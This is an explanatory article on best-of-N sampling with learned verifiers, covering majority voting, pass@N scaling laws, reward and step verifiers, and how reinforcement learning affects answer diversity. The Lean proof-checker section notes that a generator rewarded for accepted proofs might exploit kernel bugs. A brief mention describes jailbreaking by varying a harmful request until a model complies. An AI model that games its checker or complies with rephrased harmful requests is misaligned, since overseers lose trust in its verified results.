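# Best-of-N sampling with a learned verifier, and the effort settings offered to users

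## What is best-of-N sampling, and why does it need a verifier?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program gives the model the same question N times, scores each answer, and returns the one with the highest score. N may be 4, or it may run into the hundreds. The method works only if the answers differ from one run to the next and something can tell the good ones from the bad. Sampling produces varied answers without extra work, but a reliable way to judge them is harder to get, and many of the method's possible failures come from poor judging.

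A language model can answer the same question differently each time because its text is drawn at random, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Two runs on the same question can draw different tokens at any step, and each then continues from different text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so every run gives much the same answer and repeated sampling is of little use.

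A model can solve a problem on some attempts even if it fails on most. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems given to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The probability that a single attempt produced a working program was 0.9 for the first problem, 0.17 for the second and 0.005 for the third. Codex solves the third problem about once in 200 attempts, so a user who asks only once will almost certainly get a broken program.

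### The procedure and its terms

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the standard formal statement. For a prompt x:

1. Draw N answers y₁, …, y_N independently from the model's distribution over answers to x.
2. Compute a score r(x, yᵢ) for each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The *generator* is the model that writes the answers, and the *verifier* is whatever scores them. A verifier can be an ordinary program, such as a set of tests that a piece of code has to pass. It can also be a *learned verifier*, a model trained on examples to predict whether an answer is right, which it sometimes gets wrong. A *reward model* is a learned verifier whose score represents how good an answer is; developers often train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. Step 3 uses only the order of the scores, so they can be probabilities, marks out of ten or numbers with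 no natural unit.

Best-of-N sampling uses *test-time compute*, which is the computation used to answer a query with a trained model rather than to train it. Generating 16 answers takes roughly 16 times as much computation as generating one, and scoring them adds to that.

Two common measures in the literature are *pass@1*, the chance that one sample is right, and *pass@N*, the chance that at least one of N samples is right. Both require a clear distinction between right and wrong outputs, which is why *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises against using pass@N for tasks such as writing code comments, where many different outputs would be acceptable.

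Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct, so best-of-N matches it only if the verifier picks a correct sample whenever there is one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@N as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best sample. On their 164 programming problems, a refined version of Codex solved 37.7% with one sample, and at least one of 100 samples worked on 77.5%. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average token log-probability, without using the tests, 44.5% worked. This crude score achieved 6.8 points of the 39.8-point improvement possible with a perfect verifier.

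Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the relation as a product:

P(final answer right) = P(at least one candidate right) × P(a right one is picked, given that there is one)

More samples raise the first factor, while the second depends on the verifier. Yang and colleagues also saved three programs for each attempt at a task, using five inexpensive models, and compared different rules for selecting among them. Choosing the program that passed the most public example tests gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Letting the model that had written the programs judge them gave 376. Most of that shortfall occurred because the judge often returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

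### A small example

The correct result of 8 + 4 × 5 is 28, but anyone who adds before multiplying gets 60. The invented example below shows the results of five runs of a model on this problem, with the scores two verifiers give to each run's written working.

| Answer | Result | Score from a good verifier | Score from a flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 28 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
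| C | 60 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| D | 28 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| E | 60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A majority vote returns 60, by three to two. The good verifier scores B highest, so best-of-5 returns 28. The flawed verifier gives the other four answers the same scores as the good one does but overrates C, perhaps because C presents its mistake clearly, so best-of-5 returns 60.

The flawed verifier is still somewhat useful, since it ranks the right answer higher in four of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. But best-of-N returns only the top-ranked answer, so one overrated wrong answer is enough to make it fail. If the program had stopped after A and B, it would have returned the right answer, 28, but the third draw replaced it with a wrong one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states that extra samples help only if the verifier's ranking correlates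 with correctness, and that a weak verifier may select a confidently wrong answer from the larger set.

### Majority voting

Verifiers are fallible, but sampling can improve accuracy without one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed *self-consistency*, or majority voting, which samples several written-out solutions and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. It needs no second model, further training or human labels. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

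A vote requires answers that a program can match. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions whose final answer comes from a fixed set. Two solutions that end in 28 agree, but two essays rarely match word for word, and two programs can do the same job with different code. One extension, universal self-consistency, shows the model all its samples and asks it to pick the one most consistent with the rest. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses it as a baseline for free-form answers. This extension handles a wider range of questions, but it relies on the generator to judge its own answers.

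Voting has a more serious weakness, shown in the sum above, when samples share a mistake. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more votes make that answer more certain to win. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly (from 34.2% to 36.9%, and from 27.3% to 31.3%), because the chance of a right answer rose a lot on a minority of questions. The models were weak and the questions were hard, so these proportions may not hold for stronger models.

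The gap is smaller for better models, but it remains. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions, with 16 answers to each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the 16 answers still included a right one 43% of the time, and a perfect verifier could have picked it. In the remaining cases all 16 answers were wrong, so no verifier could have helped.

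In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gap a real judge can recover. They drew four samples per problem from small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Whenever the samples disagreed, they showed the distinct solutions to gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and asked it to choose one. This method is closely related to best-of-N but differs from it because the judge picks a winner instead of scoring each answer separately. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly.

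| Mathematics benchmark | One sample (pass@1) | Majority vote of 4 | Chosen by the larger model | Right answer among the 4 (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.1 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| MATH-500 | 51.6 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| JEEBench | 20.5 | 24.0 | 36.7 | 41.8 |

The judge recovered most of the correct answers that voting missed. Half of the problems were altered versions that the same judge had helped to vet, which could have inflated its score, but it also beat the vote on the unaltered originals. A more serious limitation is that Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well the larger model would have done by answering the questions itself.

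In another version, the checker had to write out, for each solution, the given facts and the conditions its strategy relied on, and mark whether each one held. With the larger model as checker, accuracy was 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points higher than with a majority vote on the three benchmarks. When each small model checked its own samples under the same instructions, accuracy was 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points lower than with the vote, though the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance. Choosing answers with a poor verifier can therefore be less accurate than taking a majority vote.

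A good verifier also helps mainly on questions where most of the samples are wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares voting with a verifier, using 32 samples per question and only questions with both right and wrong samples. Voting was nearly perfect when most samples were right, and the verifier added nothing. When right samples were in the minority, the verifier picked a right answer 92.9% of the time on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 38.3% of the time on GSM8K.

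Even when the right answer is the most common one, voting can take many samples to identify it. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its nearest rival. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while best-of-N, with a verifier that recognises the right answer, needs only on the order of 1/Δ. For a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 100 samples against 10, ignoring constants. Voting needs more because it has to establish which of two answers is more frequent, whereas best-of-N only needs the right answer to appear once for the verifier to select it.

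### Many attempts, or one longer attempt

Best-of-N and majority voting both use *parallel compute*, meaning many separate attempts that don't draw on each other. In *sequential compute*, later work builds on earlier work, as when a model reasons for longer before it answers. *s1* (2025) draws the same distinction and describes a simple way to lengthen reasoning. Whenever the model is about to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the end marker and appends "Wait", so the model continues and may catch a mistake. This raised accuracy on a competition-mathematics test from 50% to 57%. The method produces one answer and uses no verifier. Most effort settings that companies offer users also make the model reason for longer, rather than setting the number of samples.

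Sequential compute can also mean repeated revision, where the model sees its previous answer and tries again. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared revision with independent attempts on mathematics and programming, and found that independent attempts did better when each method was allowed the same number of solutions. The main cause seems to have been a lack of exploration, as models that could see their earlier answers reasoned less and often repeated themselves. This result is about repeated revision, so it isn't evidence against one long, uninterrupted line of reasoning.

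The evidence is mixed on whether several short attempts work better than one long one. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt using extended reasoning with eight attempts without it, using public tests to choose among the eight. On one programming benchmark, the eight attempts came within 0.2 points of the single long one and took about 2.3 times less time and energy. On another, the long attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and ran 1.64 times faster. The N attempts can also each be long, but the compute required then grows with both their number and their length.

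### Origins

Sampling and then ranking was first used slightly before its application to mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) credit a 2020 system for collaborative storytelling, which ranked continuations using a model of human workers' preferences. Also in 2020, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries. They used it mainly for reinforcement learning, which changes the generator, but also tried best-of-N, with N up to 2,048, as a simple but inefficient alternative. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics. They drew 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one scored highest by a verifier, which they had trained on solutions labelled right or wrong by their final answer.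 This improved results about as much as they would have expected from using a model thirty times larger. Two months later, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied the method to paragraph-length answers that a model wrote after searching the web. People preferred the best of 64 answers, as ranked by a reward model, to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time.

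## How far would more samples help if the verifier never made a mistake?

With a perfect verifier, the accuracy of best-of-N equals pass@N. For a single question this is easy to work out. Let p be the chance that one sample is right. Because the samples are independent, the chance that all N are wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Therefore

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.01, a single sample nearly always fails, but 69 samples give an even chance of at least one right answer, and 299 give a 95% chance. For any small p, these sample counts are roughly 0.7/p and 3/p. The hardest of the three Codex problems described above, with p = 0.005, would need 139 samples for an even chance and 598 for a 95% chance.

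Each extra sample adds less than the one before. Sample N + 1 matters only if the first N all failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance of solving the question. This gain is largest for questions with p close to 1/N, because the model has almost certainly solved much easier questions already and will probably fail much harder ones again. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) calculates that the gain stays above about a third of its maximum only within a roughly twentyfold range of p. At N = 100, that range runs from about 0.16% to about 3%.

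In practice nobody knows p, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard remedy comes from the 2021 paper that introduced Codex. Researchers draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of N from those n includes at least one correct sample:

estimated pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

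Here C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n.

### Growth over thousands of samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, far more than most earlier work. They ran two Llama-3 models on school mathematics, harder competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, and added smaller models on two of these tasks. They also used SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bug reports from software projects. Each attempt there was a long session of reading and editing code, so they stopped at 250 attempts per problem. The share of problems solved at least once rose steadily with the number of samples on all five tasks.

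| Model and task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of issues. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%) at about a fifth of the cost. These models are now long out of date, and the more lasting result is how the share of problems solved grew with the number of samples. The logarithm of that share approximately followed a power law, though some curves, especially those for formal proofs, fitted it poorly.

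### Why average failure falls slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law is odd. On any one question, the chance of failure is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. Doubling N squares it, so a 10% chance becomes 1%, and doubling N again makes it 0.01%. Under a power law, doubling N only divides the failure rate by a constant. In the same data, they found that each of 128 mathematics problems followed the exponential, while the average over all of them followed the power law.

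This happens because questions differ in difficulty, and a few have a very small p. Easy questions soon add almost nothing to the average failure rate, so after many samples nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest ones.

A Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, shows how this works. Suppose that p varies across questions as Beta(a, b). Its density near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), so a smaller a means more very hard questions. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives

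mean failure = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^−a for large N

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent depends only on a, while b affects the constant in front. With a = 0.5, four times as many samples halve the failures.

The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a single sample is right a third of the time on average. Every question in the first has p = 1/3, while p varies across questions in the second, following a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution.

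| Samples | Failures, all questions equally hard | Failures, difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 0.15% | 21.7% |
| 64 | under 0.000001% | 11.0% |
| 256 | effectively zero | 5.5% |

In the second benchmark, 10% of the questions have p below 1 in 100, and 1% have p below 1 in 10,000. Additional samples help less and less because every failure is evidence that the question is hard. The first sample on a randomly chosen question has a 33% chance of being right, but after 100 failures on that question, the next has only a 0.5% chance.

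The result doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, average failure falls as N^−a if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1). If very hard questions are scarcer than that, failure can fall faster than any power of N, which *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes as a second regime. Schaeffer and colleagues had an example of this in their data on jailbreaking, where an attacker varies a harmful request until a model complies. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the fall in average failure.

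One can therefore also forecast the benefit of more samples by estimating the spread of p from a modest number of samples, then calculating pass@N for larger N. This takes less compute than extending the pass@N curve, and on synthetic data it reduced the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold.

### Which checkers come close to perfect

Formal proof checkers come closest to a verifier that never makes a mistake. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users need not trust the rest of the software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts at a theorem, and one accepted proof is enough to establish it.

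Even so, kernels have bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) quotes the developers' account of one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and Lean accepted it because of a flaw in its kernel. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, a separately written checker called nanoda did not share the flaw. That is a good reason to run two checkers, although Kumar showed that one proof could exploit unrelated bugs in both. Lean's release notes for September list three such flaws, possibly including this one, that AI testing found and the developers fixed. These errors are rare and mostly require deliberate effort to exploit, but a generator rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find them.

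A more ordinary problem is that the kernel checks only the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem the writer meant. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists the usual safeguards: compare the statement with a trusted version, confirm that the proof proves exactly that statement, and run an independent checker.

Unit tests are much weaker evidence because they run a program only on selected inputs, so a program can pass them all and fail on others. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but miss its errors. *UTBoost* (2025) found 23 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with inadequate tests, and stronger tests showed that 170 of the 599 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed on those tasks were wrong. Brown and colleagues' 56% therefore probably includes some faulty patches. Tests can also reject good code. Brown and colleagues found that solutions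 listed as correct failed the tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems.

Better models haven't removed the problem. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and about a quarter of its patches that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. Giving the model a correct formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, raised the share of issues resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. But when the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Formal checking therefore shifts much of the difficulty to stating the task correctly. If a checker accepts some wrong answers, more samples can improve accuracy only up to a limit.

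### Questions that more samples do not reach

A perfect verifier can't help if no sample is right. In Brown and colleagues' tests, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data included little code. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce a right answer, but for these problems that answer's probability may be so small that no realistic number of samples would be enough.

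Independent samples can also share a mistake, because independence means only that one run does not influence another. If a model misreads a question in 999 runs out of 1,000, the chance p that a sample is correct is at most 0.001, even if the wrong answers all look different.

Lucky guesses can hide this limit on mathematics tests. Answers on AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, and almost certainly in 13,312. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*) increased the samples from 1,024 to 13,312 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 2025 test. The model reached some new correct answers, but a stronger model reviewed the reasoning and classified all of them as guesses. Under a power law with a = 0.5, thirteen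 times as many samples should have removed about 70% of the failures. The test has only 30 questions, but the result suggests that the unsolved ones had p very close to zero at that temperature.

Wu and colleagues spread their samples over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and solved more questions than with a single temperature, by an average of 7.3 percentage points across four models and five benchmarks. That average overstates the benefit, because the mixture had about twelve times as many samples as the baseline's 1,024 per question. In the equal-budget comparison on AIME 2025, the mixture still solved 6.7 percentage points more, or two questions. Some of the apparent differences between temperatures may also be due to chance. On one question, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9, but if the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both, 1,024 attempts would still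 produce no successes about one time in seven.

Orly and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, success had a single peak as temperature varied. The best mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of N, but most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to N. To see why, suppose two questions have different best temperatures, each giving a success chance of p per sample, and a compromise temperature gives both a chance of q. Splitting the budget gives each question only N/2 samples at its best temperature, so it helps only if p is more than twice q. For most questions of similar difficulty, the temperatures that work well overlap too much for that, so tuning one temperature for the intended N is usually enough.

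### Does reinforcement learning narrow the answers?

Many current models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and the training algorithm makes successful answers more likely. This reliably raises pass@1, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that it could lower pass@N for large N. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9% higher at 128 samples before this training than after it. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests. Raising the trained model's temperature didn't close the gap.

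Two studies measured the change in small Qwen models: *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives percentages before and after training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm.

| Study and benchmark | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Omni-MATH | 10.2 → 25.1 | 69.1 → 68.3 |
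| Zhou, MATH500 | 34.5 → 74.1 | 96.2 → 97.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, MATH-500 | 64.5 → 77.5 | 96.2 → 93.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 10.8 | 53.3 → 46.7 |

The overall losses at 256 samples are small next to the gains at one, and the AIME drop amounts to two questions. But Zhou found that pass@256 fell by 39 points on questions the original model could solve only rarely, with p between about 0.2% and 10%. Zhou attributes this to how the model is trained. Training typically draws eight answers per question, and by the pass@N formula, if p is 1%, all eight are wrong 92% of the time. The model then learns almost nothing from that question, while updates from easier questions make its answers more uniform, and the rare correct approach can disappear before training rewards it.

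*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also reports a loss of variety, measured directly. After GRPO, a small Qwen model's correct answers were less varied on all six mathematics benchmarks and by all three measures used. But less variety among correct answers does not in itself lower pass@N, because the formula depends only on how often the model is right.

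Researchers still disagree about whether training also adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues argued that trained models solve almost no problems that the original models could not. Yuan and colleagues found that during training, a model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on AIME 2025, the original model narrowed the gap with the trained model as it drew more samples, but never caught up at a single temperature.

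The narrowing also seems avoidable. When Zhou held the model close to its original behaviour on questions it rarely solved, pass@256 on Omni-MATH rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%, both higher than with ordinary GRPO. Yuan and colleagues concentrated training on questions with few or no successes. Their model matched or beat the original model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 was somewhat lower than with GRPO.

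All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. The original model overtook the trained one at about 8 samples on MATH-500 in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, between 16 and 64 for a 14-billion-parameter model in *What Broke & Why* (2026), and between 64 and 256 on Omni-MATH in Zhou's. Someone who draws only four or five samples is therefore likely to do better with the trained model.

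## How are learned verifiers built, and how accurate are they?

Most questions have no proof checker or good test suite, so best-of-N usually depends on a learned verifier. Developers normally build one by training or prompting a language model to output a score.

| Design | Trained on | Output | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | Whole solutions, labelled right or wrong | Probability that the answer is right | One pass over the text |
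| Preference reward model | People's choices between two answers | A number with no natural unit | One pass over the text |
| Step verifier | Labels on individual steps | Probability that each step is right | One pass over the text |
| Generative verifier | Written checks, or rewards for correct verdicts | Reasoning, then a verdict | About as much as writing an answer |
| Generator as its own judge | Nothing extra | A verdict or a score | About as much as writing an answer, if it reasons first |
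| Combined weak verifiers | The verifiers' own scores, plus a few labels | One combined probability | The sum of all the separate checks |

A model processes an existing text much faster than it generates one of the same length, because it can process all the tokens in parallel instead of one at a time.

### Scoring the finished answer

Later outcome verifiers followed the design that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained their verifier on 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems, labelling each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. The verifier predicted after every token whether the solution would turn out to be correct. In the end, this worked better than a single prediction after the last token, perhaps because the model had to follow the reasoning throughout.

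A large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the greater chance that a larger search would find a wrong solution that the verifier scores very highly. They got better results by choosing the most common answer among several top-ranked solutions. With 100 samples, it was best to use the top three to five solutions, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30.

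Many tasks, such as writing a summary, have no right answer to supply the labels. Developers then train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues describe the usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would not change these probabilities. This makes scores hard to compare across prompts, but best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt.

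### Scoring each step

A label on the final answer shows that a solution went wrong but not where. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-mathematics problems. For most of the data, labellers stopped at a solution's first mistake. They mainly saw wrong solutions that the current verifier had scored highly, because these exposed its errors. A smaller simulation suggested that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

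The trained verifier gives each step a probability of being right, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. The product slightly favours short solutions, since every extra step multiplies the score by a number below one.

A generator based on GPT-4 solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when this verifier chose among 1,860 solutions per problem. The step verifier beat an outcome verifier at every N, and its lead grew with N. On 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 samples each, the step verifier reached 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The outcome verifier's small lead over voting came entirely from the competition questions. It did worse than voting in calculus (68.9% against 80.0%), chemistry and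 physics.

The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical sets of solutions, using their large step verifier to supply the labels. Step labels still gave better results than outcome labels at every training set size. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage in final accuracy on school maths. Lightman and colleagues attributed that earlier result to the amount of labelling, because in their own data a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels.

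Human step labels are expensive. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead had the generator finish the problem several times from each step of a solution, and used its success rate as the label for that step. Their step verifier consistently beat an outcome verifier. But, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify*, such labels measure whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, so an invalid step can get a high label if the generator often recovers from it.

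### Verifiers that reason before judging

The verifiers above output only a score. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained a language model to write out a check of the solution and then give its verdict as ordinary text. This verifier was more accurate than those that only output a score, even though another model had written the example checks and some of them contained errors. Writing out the check also takes more compute. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts one call to this kind of judge as equal to generating one more answer.

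More recent work trains these verifiers by reinforcement learning. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), the verifier receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the true label and −1 otherwise. On MATH500, using an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model to choose among 128 samples per problem gave 45.2% accuracy. A trained verifier built on a similar Llama model gave 60.6%, and one built on Qwen3-4B gave 79.0%. Rewarding only the verdict can also make a verifier better at finding the faulty step, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presumably because locating the mistake helps the model reach the correct verdict.

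A capable model can also act as a verifier with no extra training. The usual method is to ask it for a mark, but marks are coarse. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that 27% of comparisons between two attempts at the same task ended in a tie. Their remedy uses the probabilities that the model gives to every possible mark and takes the weighted average:

score = Σ (probability of mark g) × (value of mark g)

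When the verifier's mark is an average weighted by probability, a model that assigns 60% probability to a 5 and 40% to a 4 gives 4.6 instead of 5. One check scored this way was as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary checks. In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared a right and a wrong attempt 100 times. With ordinary marks, the right attempt scored higher 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties at random would have picked it about 56 times. With averaged marks on a finer scale, the right attempt scored higher 77 times, but the wrong one scored higher 23 times, which never happened with ordinary marks.

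Results are often poor when a model judges its own answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried this on four sets of questions with 100 samples each. Accuracy averaged 68.2%, compared with 68.4% for a single unchecked sample. One possible reason is that a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own proofs than in those of two other models. However, GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's proofs, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

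Pandit and colleagues also report that, encouragingly, models were right more often when judging the steps of their own proofs than when writing them. This standard is easy to meet, because a judge that accepts every step would match the generator's accuracy without catching a single error.

### Combining weak verifiers

Dozens of open reward models and judges are available, but averaging their scores works badly because poor verifiers count as much as good ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which weights each verifier by an estimate of its accuracy. The hard part is estimating accuracy with very few labelled answers.

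Weaver first turns every score into a vote to accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. Let π be the share of answers that are right, aᵢ the chance that verifier i accepts a right answer, and bᵢ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

P(i and j both accept) = π aᵢ aⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢ bⱼ

The left side can be calculated without labels by counting how often two verifiers agree. The researchers estimated π from the labelled 1% of questions, usually five to ten of them. Each pair of verifiers adds an equation, and with enough pairs Weaver can solve for all the a's and b's. It then applies Bayes' rule to the votes on each answer to calculate the probability that the answer is right.

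The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and 33 verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 68.4% |
| 100 samples, unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| 100 samples, majority vote | 72.2% |
| 100 samples, single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
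| 100 samples, Weaver | 87.7% |
| Right answer among the 100 (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the accuracy gap between taking one sample and choosing among many with a perfect verifier, and no other method in the table came close. But it takes a lot of computation, because running 33 verifiers on 100 samples requires up to 3,300 checks per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. They trained it on 80% of the questions in a dataset and tested it on the rest, so it may be less accurate on other kinds of questions.

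The assumption that verifiers make independent mistakes is also doubtful. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Adding verifiers does little to catch such answers, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw smaller gains with each verifier they added.

### Measuring a verifier's accuracy

A verifier can make two kinds of error, rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure hides the balance between them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several verifiers on 292 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites, which experts had marked as successes or failures. One of them, Kev-4B, is a small model that outputs probabilities. It accepted an attempt if it put the chance of success at 0.5 or more. Working back from the published percentages gives these counts:

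| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 81 | 43 |
| Verifier rejected | 11 | 157 |
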